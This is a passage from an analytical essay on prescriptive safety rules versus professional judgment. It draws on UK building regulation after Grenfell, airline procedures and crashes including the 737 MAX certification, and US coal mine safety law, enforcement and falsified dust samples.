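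Developers complain that the paperwork now delays both new homes and urgent repairs. In December 2025 a House of Lords committee called the delays unacceptable and said that holding up vital repairs does not improve safety. Residents who wait 44 weeks for approval to replace flammable cladding live with it for 36 weeks longer than lawmakers intended. Loc reports that the number of blocks under monitoring for possible cladding work rose by 12% between January and October 2026, to 4,697. Some of that increase may come from surveyors finding more unsafe buildings rather than from the regulator's delays.

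The Building Safety Regulator has replied that many applications were poor, and in January 2026 it described invalid applications as ones "lacking basic detail". This is plausible, because developers who used to complete their designs during construction now had to do so beforehand. But applicants complained that the regulator had not explained clearly enough what it wanted. For each application, the regulator also had to assemble a team from council building control, fire services and other experts, an arrangement close to the joint authority that Hackitt recommended. Because it was short of specialists, even a developer with a perfect application could wait months for a team.

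In August 2025 the regulator set up an Innovation Unit, whose own specialists handle applications for new towers. The regulator later began processing other applications in batches and published a plan for speeding up repairs. In January 2026 the government moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the workplace safety regulator and made it a separate body. The regulator also made more use of "approval with requirements", which lets work begin before the developer has supplied every detail. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* (2025) attributes many of that autumn's approvals to this route. The route saves time, but it can also raise the approval rate without any improvement in the designs.

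These figures don't show how many unsafe buildings the regulator has stopped. The regulator may reject an application because an engineer spotted an escape stair that would fill with smoke, or because the applicant forgot to attach a drawing. Only the first kind of rejection directly prevents harm, though a missing drawing can also hide a bad design. The next stage, Gateway 3, comes before people move in. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* calls it a test of organisational record-keeping. Good records would have been useful at Grenfell, where people lost track of who had approved what, but a file can be complete even if nobody has inspected the wall it describes.

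The delays are poor evidence against prescriptive rules. The ban on combustible cladding is easy to apply, since an official only has to check a material's fire class against the law. Officials need much more time to judge whether a whole design "adequately" resists fire and whether the developer's plans for managing the work are good enough. Leveson warned that safety cases would require regulators to have the expertise for this kind of judgment. More precise requirements for common types of building could shorten the queue and leave specialists more time for unusual ones.

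Returning to the old system would remove the queue, but that system approved Grenfell's cladding and left thousands of other blocks that may need repairs. Parliament is now considering another Building Safety Bill, which would put more pressure on owners to fix unsafe buildings, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the biggest practical causes of delay to remain. On 7 December 2026 the government opened an independent review, led by Jennifer Rubin, of the whole regime. EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Rubin will examine which buildings the strictest rules should cover and whether the compliance work is proportionate to the risk, and deliver a final report by September 2027.

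## Detailed procedures and pilots' judgment in commercial aviation

An airline crew may have only seconds to judge a failing engine, so airlines make many decisions in advance and write them down. Pilots read checklists aloud before take-off and landing and confirm each item. The pilot who is not at the controls makes standard callouts at set heights and speeds. When something breaks, the crew opens a quick-reference handbook of short checklists for particular faults, or follows the on-screen version in newer aircraft. Manuals also set limits on speed, weight and wind. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, if required equipment fails in flight, the captain must follow the procedure in the airline's approved manual.

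Most of these are prescriptive rules for the pilot. But the airline writes the manual, usually starting from the manufacturer's, and the regulator approves it.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. Eight were fatal, and 394 people on board died. The fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

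Procedures explain only part of this record. Amalberti (2023), a French specialist in aviation and medical safety, writes in *Safety tested by humans and organisations* that the accident rate for commercial jets fell from 7 per million departures in 1972 to about 1 in 2017, and that better engines, air traffic control, automation and training in teamwork contributed. Written rules also work better in some places than in others. African airlines averaged 9.37 accidents per million flights in 2021–25 and North Asian airlines 0.18, although the same international standards apply to both.

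### Arrangements that leave room for judgment

US aviation regulations allow captains to break the rules in an emergency. Under 14 CFR 91.3(b), in the eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a captain facing an emergency that requires immediate action may "deviate from any rule of this part", meaning the general flight rules. Airline captains have a wider power. *Emergencies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets them take any action they consider necessary, and depart from prescribed procedures, weather limits and the aviation regulations as far as safety requires. They must report the deviation in writing afterwards, so the regulator learns where its rules did not fit.

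Permission to improvise is of little use to pilots who have never practised it. One airline that the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, studied ran a two-day simulator programme twice a year. On the first day, crews flew a realistic flight on which things went wrong, then did exercises. On the second day, they took a proficiency check.

Pilots also train their judgment through crew resource management, which developed after accidents in the 1970s in which captains ignored their colleagues or crews lost track of the flight. Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm (1999), in *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations*, say it aims to get crew members to spot threats, tell the captain and agree on a plan. They found that good programmes measurably improved crews' performance, but that others were "mere exercises in compliance with requirements".

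Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. If a pilot reports a breach of the rules within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence for it. The protection does not cover deliberate breaches, crimes or accidents. Excluding deliberate breaches is defensible, since few passengers would want immunity for a pilot who ignores rules on purpose, but it also means that the system is likely to miss many of the times when pilots knowingly work around a bad procedure.

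### How often crews deviate on purpose

Airlines fill some of that gap with line operations safety audits (LOSA). The FAA's *AC 120-90* (2006) describes trained observers who ride in the cockpit on scheduled flights and record what the crew does. The observations are confidential, and pilots face no penalty for what observers see.

*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports results from an archive of more than 20,000 such flights at over 70 airlines. On 49% of them, observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure. Crews skipped callouts, recited checklists from memory and continued landings they should have abandoned. About a fifth of the deliberate departures had a bad outcome, such as a further error.

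Flights with no deliberate departure from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors. Those with one averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5, although all three groups faced about the same number of outside difficulties. A tired or careless crew will skip more callouts and also make more mistakes, so these figures don't show that skipping a callout causes other mistakes. Part of the link also comes from how observers coded the flights. If a crew missed the same call four or five times, observers recorded the omissions as one deliberate departure, even though the crew could simply have forgotten.

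Accident statistics need the same caution, because a count of deviations before crashes shows little about their danger without a count from flights that landed safely. In a 2012 speech, Sumwalt, then a member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, cited a review that found deliberate non-compliance to be a factor in 40% of accidents. But 49% of ordinary flights also include a deliberate departure from procedure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a deviation can occur in an accident without contributing to it.

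Landing approaches show how crews come to discount a sensible rule. LOSA observers count an approach as unstable if, close to the ground, the aircraft is too fast, too slow, descending too steeply or off its path. About 4% of flights had an unstable approach, and only 3% of those crews broke off and tried again. Another 87% continued to an uneventful landing, and 10% landed long, short or well away from the centre of the runway. Crews that continued therefore had an uneventful landing about nine times in ten, and each one makes the limit look overcautious.

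A high rate of deviation can also mean that the procedures are bad. Helmreich and colleagues found that deliberate deviations made up 17% of errors in one fleet and 53% in another at the same airline. They thought complacent pilots and poorly designed procedures were probably both to blame. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell (2024) found deliberate deviations on 40% of 700 US military transport flights and proposed treating them as signs of a flawed process. In *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, Merritt and Klinect (2006) write that high rates often indicate too many procedures.

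Merritt and Klinect also report which errors lead to trouble. Procedural errors, such as missed callouts and checklist items, made up half of all errors but less than a quarter of those that led to another error or put the aircraft in an unsafe condition. Three-quarters of these more serious errors were mistakes in handling the aircraft or its automation. This is a reason to prune minor procedures, but not to treat checklists as a formality. In 2008 a Spanair crew in Madrid did not set the wing flaps and missed the checks that would have revealed the mistake. The aircraft crashed on take-off, and 154 people died.

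Continental Airlines learned from its first full audit, in 1996, that it had no clear guidelines on when to abandon an approach. It set up committees from several departments to address the problems and gave all its pilots a day's training. By its next audit, in 2000, approaches outside the limits had fallen by 70%. The figure comes from the airline, and the effect of the training can't be separated from that of other changes. But the 1996 audit did show that pilots needed a more precise rule.

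### Four emergencies beyond the checklist

On 19 July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. According to the newsletter Lessons From The Flight Deck, the captain, Al Haynes, looked for a checklist for this failure, but none existed. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, with help from an instructor travelling as a passenger. According to the NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*, 111 of the 296 people on board died when the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. Investigators later had other pilots try the same method in a simulator, and concluded that a safe landing was virtually impossible.

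No airline had trained anyone for the engine failure that disabled all three hydraulic systems on United Airlines 232, but United had trained its crews to share work and use whatever help was available. In *Case Study United Airlines 232*, Albright credits a decade of that training for the crew's performance. Albright also argues that the NTSB blamed United's engine maintenance too much and the FAA's approach to certification too little, since one engine failure should never have disabled all three systems.

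On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese less than 3,000 feet above New York and lost almost all engine power. The manufacturer's checklist for losing both engines was designed for a failure at cruising height, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started the auxiliary generator long before the checklist called for it, which preserved electrical power and the computer protections that help to prevent a stall. Meanwhile, the first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, used the handbook to try to restart the engines. They landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board survived.

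After the Hudson landing, the NTSB recommended new checklists for losing both engines at low altitude, which could turn what that crew improvised into a procedure for later crews. Amalberti (2013) therefore goes too far in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* when he complains that aviation regulators treated the landing as a stroke of luck and learned nothing from it. Luck did matter, since it was daylight and ferries were close by.

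The crew of Qantas flight 32 had too many procedures and had to judge which to follow. On 4 November 2010 an engine exploded on their Airbus A380 shortly after it left Singapore, cutting wiring and damaging fuel, hydraulic and braking systems. The aircraft's computer displayed dozens of fault messages, each with its own checklist, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. Some messages called for transferring fuel, but the crew declined because they could not tell whether the damaged system would leak. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described giving up on the list of what had failed and asking instead what still worked. The flight happened to have five pilots in the cockpit, rather than the three normal for an A380 on that route. They calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare, and nobody on board was hurt.

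Swissair flight 111 is the usual example of a crew that followed its checklists for too long. On 2 September 1998, the pilots smelled smoke on the way from New York to Geneva. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003), which relies on a newspaper account of the flight, reports that the co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, but the captain said not to descend too fast and insisted on covering the smoke and fire checklists. The aircraft crashed into the sea near Halifax, Canada, killing all 229 people on board.

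The Canadian investigators' final report, published a few months after Dekker finished revising the paper, weakens the example. The investigators concluded that the fire would have prevented a safe landing even if the crew had headed straight for Halifax at the first smell of smoke. The captain's caution therefore probably did not cause any deaths. The checklist was still poor. It could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after the pilots noticed the smell. It also lacked an instruction at the start to begin preparing to land.

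### Dekker's double bind

Dekker uses the Swissair crash to describe a double bind. When people die, investigators can blame the pilots for inflexibility if they stuck to a procedure that did not fit the situation, or for disobedience if they departed from it without knowing enough. Airlines tend to teach that following procedures keeps people safe, as in Hale and Borys's first model, which gives pilots little help in deciding when it won't.

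Punishing deviations does not solve this problem, because pilots will then demand stronger evidence before they depart from a procedure, and they may not have time to gather it. Telling everyone to use common sense has the opposite fault, since pilots will depart from procedures on too little evidence. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 unusual events, with the written procedure wrong in 100 of them.

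| How crews decide | Necessary departures they make, out of 100 | Harmful departures they make, out of 900 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They depart readily | 90 | 180 |
| They fear punishment and wait for strong evidence | 50 | 18 |
| They have learned to tell the cases apart | 90 | 18 |

Stricter enforcement moves crews from the top row to the middle one, which replaces one kind of mistake with the other. Only greater skill gets them to the bottom row. Dekker therefore wants organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people to judge when to adapt, but admits that how to teach this "remains elusive". The airline industry has made more progress with monitoring, through LOSA, than with teaching pilots to handle real surprises.

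### Lost skills and surplus rules

Amalberti doubts that a very safe industry can have both detailed procedures and people who are good at improvising. In the 2013 chapter, Amalberti describes total safety as the sum of "controlled safety", which comes from rules and prohibitions, and "managed safety", which comes from people adapting. Fishing skippers have few rules, many accidents and constant practice at improvising, while airline pilots have many rules, few accidents and little such practice. Amalberti roughly estimates that aviation handles 40% of its risks by refusing to fly or waiting for better conditions, 55% by following procedures in good conditions, and 2–5% by improvising. Pilots who rarely face exceptional situations lose the ability to handle them, and Amalberti knows of no way to preserve that ability while keeping the full benefit of the procedures.

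The best-documented loss is in manual flying skills. After an accident and a near-disaster involving Airbus A310s in 1995, investigators criticised how little hand-flying training pilots had. Amalberti writes that the authorities refused to restore that training because they did not want to encourage "heroes" who depart from procedures. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude. LOSA observers linked 70% of unstable approaches to poor hand flying with no obvious outside cause.

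Automation is a more direct cause of this loss than checklists are, though airline policies of keeping the autopilot on also contributed. The industry has partly returned to practicing manual skills. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to give pilots more practice at flying by hand, and it required them to train pilots in recovering from full stalls by March 2019. The stall training requirement is itself a prescriptive rule, and it covers practice that airlines were already free to provide.

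Amalberti also argues that adding rules eventually stops helping. Accidents in a very safe industry are rare but receive enormous attention, and managers respond by adding procedures to protect themselves. These procedures pile up, like safety clutter on building sites, because nobody knows which ones work. Amalberti's 2022 slides, *Approaches to safety one size does not fit all*, add that breaking rules becomes normal when people cannot obey them all. But Amalberti does not conclude that airlines should relax their rules, and warns that training pilots to deviate from procedures might make flying less safe.

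The accident record gives his argument mixed support. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* noted that the jet accident rate had levelled off in the 1980s and 1990s. The rate later fell again, and IATA's figures imply that fatal accidents became about 37% less frequent between 2012–16 and 2021–25. The 2021–25 rate is based on only about 31 fatal accidents, so chance may explain part of the change. The number of procedures kept growing while safety improved, but this does not show that the added procedures helped.

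### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots can follow a procedure only if whoever wrote it understood the aircraft. Amalberti describes Boeing 737s of the late 1980s that had a button for holding the current height. Boeing disabled the button during the final approach to meet a regulatory requirement for automatic landings in poor visibility. Pilots who did not know this were surprised when they pressed the button, and they reacted badly. This caused several accidents and serious incidents before Boeing changed the design.

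The same problem occurred on a much larger scale with the 737 MAX. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault within about four seconds and respond with an existing checklist. The NTSB concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect pilots. A congressional investigation found in September 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also obtained the FAA's agreement to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had a commercial reason to keep the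 system obscure, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

The FAA delegates much of its approval work to employees of the manufacturer. Congressional investigators found several occasions when these employees knew of problems and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. An engineer asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design went ahead. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical specialists on other safety questions after Boeing objected. After the crashes, Boeing made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to aircraft programme managers, which suggests it thought the old arrangement had weakened them.

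Compliance did take the place of safety in this case, since Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The detailed rules were partly responsible, because training requirements rose in steps according to how much the new aircraft differed from the old one, which gave Boeing a reason to make MCAS look minor. But the certification system left Boeing to make the decisive judgments about how pilots would react and how serious a failure would be. In 2021 the company also admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Looser rules would have left more decisions to the same people. A specific ban on letting one sensor trigger a system like MCAS would have stopped the design, and the corrected version compares two sensors.

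On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedures required workers to record the removal, which would have prompted an inspection of the reinstalled panel, but nobody recorded it.

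The missing form would have triggered a real check. In its 2025 report, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and the FAA for ineffective enforcement against problems that had recurred for years. It also found the instruction on removing parts so unclear that workers could not reliably tell when they needed a record. Dekker had described a similar gap among airline mechanics. Their supervisors took a signature to mean that the mechanic had followed the procedure, while the mechanics took it to mean that they had got the job done despite missing tools, missing parts and too little time.

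Employees who sign off on aircraft have continued to face pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. It alleged that one employee had pressed another, who held delegated authority, to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the second employee had found that the aircraft did not comply.

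### When procedures and judgment support each other

During the Hudson River ditching, the first officer worked through the checklist, which left the captain free to fly and think. In the multitask model's terms, following the checklist and using judgment were complements. The captain had legal authority to take steps out of order, and the pilots had practised working together. Pilots also share the risk of a crash with their passengers, which gives them a strong reason to care whether a procedure makes sense. Boeing's managers did not face that risk when they decided what to tell pilots about MCAS.

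An organisation without a long operating history can still copy some of these conditions. It can let the person in charge depart from a rule and explain why afterwards, protect people who report mistakes, and have the specialists who sign approvals report to a manager who isn't responsible for the delivery date.

Finding out which procedures are wrong is harder, and airlines depend on millions of similar flights to do it. An unstable approach happens on about one flight in 25, so an audit of a few hundred flights will record several. A fatal accident happens once in 5.6 million flights, so an airline with 1,000 flights a day would average one about every 15 years. Airlines therefore have to pool their accident reports and study less serious events between accidents.

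Reports of less serious incidents can be hard to interpret. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, found that incident reports on Norway's main railways rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. The rise could mean more hazards, more alert staff or a greater willingness to report, and there were too few accidents to tell which. Pooling accident findings across countries can also fail when states don't complete their reports. IATA found that states had completed only 63% of the accident reports due for 2019–23, and 19% in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate.

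Fast feedback also requires people to report the right facts. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. Their written report did not mention switching off the motor, and the airline sent the aircraft out again the next morning. After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots of the existing checklist and let the rest of the fleet keep flying. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed less than five months later. A simulator could not have properly prepared the crews in either crash, because pilots can use it to rehearse only the faults that its designers know about and choose to include.

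## Whether detailed rules reduced deaths in coal mining and other hazardous work

American coal mining used to kill so many people that a law's effect could appear in the death rate within a few years, whereas fatal airline accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a new rule has worked. In 1968 an explosion near Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners. The next year Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which ISHN's *Historic coal mine safety law turns 45* (2015) calls the toughest worker safety law of its time.

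### What the 1969 Act required

| Hazard underground | Main requirement | Form of rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roof falls | Follow a roof support plan that the government has approved, and never go beyond the last permanent support without a temporary one | Management-based and prescriptive |
| Methane | Improve the ventilation at 1% methane; at 1.5%, cut the power and withdraw the miners | Prescriptive |
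| Coal dust explosions | Spread crushed rock until at least 65% of the dust on mine surfaces cannot burn | Prescriptive |
| Stale or gassy air | Deliver at least 9,000 cubic feet of air a minute close to where miners are cutting | Outcome standard |
| Black lung disease | Keep dust in the air below 3 milligrams per cubic metre, and below 2 from the end of 1972 | Outcome standard |

The Act was therefore a mixture, although most of it was specific enough for an inspector to check with a tape measure or a meter. Mine operators wrote their own roof plans, but once an official approved a plan, breaking it was a violation like any other.

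Enforcement was unusually strong. The Act required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine and two at every surface mine, with a fine for every violation (Kniesner and Leeth, 2003, *Data Mining Mining Data*). Inspectors could also order miners out until the operator fixed a hazard. By 2000 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which now enforces the law, was spending more than 150 times as much per coal miner as OSHA spent per worker in the industries it covered.

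### Deaths since 1900

The rates in this table come from dividing the deaths in MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* by the number of miners.

| Period | Average deaths a year | Deaths per 100,000 miners a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1900–09 | 2,141 | 362 |
| 1930–39 | 1,320 | 233 |
| 1950–59 | 483 | 153 |
| 1960–69 | 266 | 174 |
| 1970–79 | 155 | 78 |
| 1980–89 | 94 | 46 |
| 2000–09 | 32 | 27 |
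| 2016–25 | 10 | 14 |

The death rate rose slightly in the 1960s and then fell by 55% in the decade after the Act. In 2025, eight of about 62,000 coal miners died at work. MSHA began counting office workers as miners in 1973, which makes the Act look slightly more effective than it was.

But the rate had already fallen by 58% between the 1900s and the 1950s, when federal inspectors had little power. The economic historian Mark Aldrich attributes the earlier improvement in American workplaces largely to laws, passed by 44 states between 1911 and 1921, that made employers compensate injured workers. In coal, better explosion prevention and a shift from underground to surface mining also helped.

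### Why the early state laws did little

Pennsylvania passed the first state coal mine safety law in 1869, and the other main coal states followed by 1912. Yet Aldrich's figures show that the annual death rate in American soft-coal mines rose from 2.52 per thousand workers in 1890–94 to 3.53 in 1900–04, while the British rate fell from 1.61 to 1.28.

The economist Price Fishback found that only three kinds of these state laws lowered accident rates: those requiring foremen to visit miners more often, those requiring safer explosives, and those banning miners from riding on coal cars. Fishback (2006) points out in *The Irony of Reform* that all three partly policed the miners, which suited employers. Other rules failed because miners ignored them. Illinois and West Virginia banned blasting coal without first cutting under the seam, but miners kept doing it because the alternative was to lie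 on their sides for hours hacking at the rock.

Mine owners had helped write many of these laws, and states often did not pay for enough inspectors. In 1902 most coal states spent less than $2 per miner (in 1967 prices) on inspection. States with larger mines tended to spend less per miner. Fishback takes this as a sign of the owners' influence, though large mines may also be cheaper to inspect per miner. Accident rates were lower where inspection budgets were higher.

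The federal railway law of 1893 did better. It required freight trains to have air brakes and automatic couplers, which meant workers no longer had to step between moving cars to join them. Aldrich reports that coupling deaths among American train crews fell from 1.73 per thousand in 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. Railways had started fitting the equipment before the law passed, partly because it made them more productive, and the law sped this up. Congress later added many detailed rules for locomotives and freight cars, but they had little effect because they dealt with minor risks.

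A rule therefore seems to succeed only if it targets a common cause of death, requires a remedy that works, and someone regularly checks compliance. Most early state mining rules lacked regular checks. Under the 1969 Act, inspectors who could stop production visited every quarter.

### What caused the fall after 1969

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, used an interrupted time-series analysis to compare the federal coal laws of 1941, 1952 and 1969. The method estimates the trend in the death rate before a law, and then whether the rate dropped or began to fall faster afterwards. For a single law, a simple version is

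death rate = a + b·(year) + c·(law in force) + d·(years since the law)

where "law in force" is 0 before the law and 1 after it. A negative c means an immediate drop, and a negative d means a steeper decline. Lewis-Beck and Alford found that the laws of 1941 and 1969 significantly reduced the death rate, but they did not find this for the 1952 law.

Detailed rules alone do not easily explain this result. The 1941 law set no binding standards, and only let federal inspectors enter mines and publicise what they found. The 1952 law set binding standards, but it exempted mines with fewer than 15 workers and focused on explosions and other disasters, although roof falls killed more people in most years.

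An interrupted time series also cannot separate the effect of a law from other changes at the same time, such as the growth of surface mining. Suppose, with invented rates, that 200 of every 100,000 underground miners and 60 of every 100,000 surface miners die each year. If the underground share of the workforce drops from 80% to 60%, the overall rate falls from 172 to 144 per 100,000 without any mine becoming safer. However, Weeks and Fox (1983) looked at underground miners separately in *Fatality Rates and Regulatory Policies in Bituminous Coal Mining, United States, 1959-1981*. They found that the death rate did not decline between 1950 and 1969 but fell significantly between 1970 and 1980.

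The same finding shows that new technology is only part of the explanation. Roof bolts, steel rods that pin layers of rock together, spread quickly through American mines from the late 1940s. If bolts had been enough, underground deaths should have become rarer in the 1950s and 1960s. The mining engineer Christopher Mark has called their introduction a "cautionary tale" because the expected reduction in deaths took so long. Bolts probably made it practical to support a roof properly, and the Act then forced operators to do it.

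Slower work may also have saved lives. Output per underground miner fell sharply in the 1970s, partly because of the new rules. *Work Intensity and Worker Safety in Early Twentieth-Century Coal Mining* (2018) uses data from about 500 mines to estimate that working 10% faster raised deaths by about 5%. If that relationship still held in the 1970s, some of the Act's benefit came from producing less coal per shift, which was also one of its main drawbacks.

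Other kinds of mine provide a rough comparison for the long-run trend in coal. Figures from MSHA's *Metal/Nonmetal Fatalities for 1900 through 2025* imply that the death rate in metal, stone and similar mines fell by 85% between 1959–62 and 2022–25, compared with 91% in coal. Those mines also came under federal rules, but later, and the rules were much weaker at first. The coal Act can't explain the whole decline in coal's death rate since the 1960s, but the abrupt fall in the 1970s is much harder to explain without it.

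### Whether more enforcement prevents more injuries

Kniesner and Leeth studied the effect of additional enforcement once the rules were well established. They ran more than 200 regressions on quarterly records from underground coal mines for 1983–97, and only one met their criteria for showing that more enforcement reduced injuries. From that regression, they calculated that preventing one injury would take 3,584 extra inspections and cost about $464,000, for a benefit of about $219,000.

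The cost calculation appears to be wrong by a factor of several hundred. The regression predicts injuries at one mine, so 3,584 inspections spread over the 572 mines in the sample would prevent about one injury at each mine, or 572 in total. That is roughly six inspections, and $800 in inspectors' wages, per injury prevented. Nearly all the other regressions showed no clear benefit, and the correction does not change that. But those results concern small changes in enforcement at mines that already had four or five safety inspections a quarter, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if the rules disappeared.

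A sudden policy change allowed a better test in October 2007, when MSHA, which had been missing some of its required inspections, promised to complete all of them. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, compared mines of all kinds by how much their local office had increased inspections. Where the increase was above the median, accidents fell by roughly 40% at surface mines and 20% at underground ones. Accidents did not fall elsewhere. The underground figure is surprisingly large for a 10% rise in inspections, so the offices with larger increases may have differed in other ways too.

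MSHA had also raised its fines in April 2007, with no detectable effect before the extra inspections began. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977), an earlier evaluation of the 1969 Act, also found that inspectors reduced deaths and injuries while fines made a negligible difference. Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that mine operators may treat a fine as the price of a violation, as parents did at the Haifa day-care centres. The fines may also have been too small to matter. Between 1983 and 1997, 95% of coal citations carried an initial fine under $447 in 2002 dollars, whereas an order to withdraw miners could stop production for days.

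Miners on the United Mine Workers' safety committees carry out their own inspections, accompany MSHA's inspectors and can shut down a dangerous section in extreme cases. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, found that unionised underground mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29–83% fewer deaths than comparable non-union mines between 1993 and 2010. The union mines also reported more injuries overall, which suggests that non-union mines were leaving minor ones out of their records. Studies of the 1970s found no such advantage for union mines, so unions probably do not explain the sharp fall in deaths at that time, except by helping to get the Act passed. All the mines Morantz compared were under the same federal rules, so the difference came from how people applied the rules and what they did beyond them.

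### Falsified dust samples

The dust limit in the same Act led to years of box-ticking and fraud. Mine operators collected many of the dust samples themselves. A miner wore a pump that drew air through a filter for a shift, and the operator sent the filter to the government for weighing.

In 1991 the Labor Department alleged about 4,700 cases of tampering with coal dust samples at some 850 underground mines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Charges Fraud in Coal Dust Samples*. Officials said people had often blown or vacuumed dust off the filters, and the Labor Secretary, Lynn Martin, spoke of "an addiction to cheat" among mine owners (*Government Plans to Fine Coal Companies $5 Million*). The industry denied the allegations, and most of them did not hold up. The main evidence was a pale patch in the centre of the filters, and the federal commission that hears mining appeals ruled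 that such a patch alone did not prove tampering, according to a summary by the legal website Ezel.

Other cases undoubtedly involved fraud. Ezel's *Order of Dismissal* concerns Triangle Research, a contractor that sampled dust for a mining company. Its staff admitted fabricating samples, and two of them went to prison.

The government responded in 1991 by requiring tamper-resistant filter cassettes, which made it harder to remove dust from a filter but did not prevent people from moving the whole device. The Justice Department's *Two Sentenced for Cheating on Coal Mine Dust Sampling* reports that two safety directors at Armstrong Coal in Kentucky took monitors off miners between 2013 and 2015 and put them in clean air. Each received six months' probation. In October 2020, inspectors at another Kentucky company, Black Diamond, found a monitor above ground in a first aid trailer. According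 to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Coal Company, Employee Sentenced for Falsifying Dust Samples, Lying* (2023), the company was fined $200,000, and the employee responsible received six months in prison and six months of home detention.

A lawyer for miners and a former mine safety official told the radio station WKMS that cheating on dust samples was widespread. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how widespread, because successful cheating makes a dusty mine's records look like those of a mine with little dust. MSHA announced that average dust levels reached a record low in 2020, which is reassuring only to the extent that the samples were collected honestly.

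### Why roofs are easier to regulate than dust

If a mine leaves out a roof bolt, an inspector can still see the gap three weeks later. But dust levels change from hour to hour, and a mine can lower them during a sampling shift by slowing its cutting machine or turning on more water sprays, then go back to normal the next day.

Roof falls and black lung also cause harm at different speeds. A roof fall injures people immediately, stops production and leaves fallen rock for investigators to examine. Black lung usually takes ten years or more to develop, by which time the miner may work for someone else. Miners under a bad roof have an urgent reason to speak up, while those who object to dust fraud often fear losing their jobs and being unable to find work at other mines nearby, according to HuffPost's *Coal Company Officials Indicted For Allegedly Hiding Risk Of Black Lung Disease*.

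The dust limit probably did a lot of good despite the fraud. Kniesner and Leeth cite government X-ray surveys in which the share of miners with black lung fell from 11% in 1970–73 to 2.8% in 1992–96. They note that better technology, union pressure and less smoking may have contributed.

The disease then came back. In 2018 government researchers reported that it affected more than 10% of miners with at least 25 years' experience, and about 20% of those in central Appalachia. Fraud probably explains only part of this. As the thick seams ran out, miners had to cut through more rock, which contains silica, a mineral that damages the lungs much more than coal dust does. The old rules lowered a mine's dust limit if its samples contained a lot of silica, but did not limit silica separately.

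Safety compliance did become a paperwork exercise at mines that faked their dust samples, mainly because the companies took the measurements and had something to lose from an honest result, like the English ambulance trusts that timed their own responses. The amount of detail in the rules mattered less. The dust limit was an outcome standard, and a looser duty to keep dust "reasonably low" would have given the companies even more control over the evidence. Compliance with prescriptive rules on the number of water sprays or the flow of air is harder to fake, because an inspector can count the sprays and measure the airflow.

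### Two sets of books at Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 men. It was the worst American coal mining disaster in 40 years. Federal investigators concluded in 2011 that worn cutting equipment had ignited a pocket of methane. The flames then spread through coal dust that the owner, Massey Energy, had not covered with enough crushed rock.

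Massey staff noted hazards in a production book for the company's own use, but left many of them out of the examination book that the law required and inspectors read. Guards at the gate also warned people underground when inspectors arrived, which gave them time to fix or hide problems. Doctors found black lung in 17 of the 24 victims who had enough lung tissue to check.

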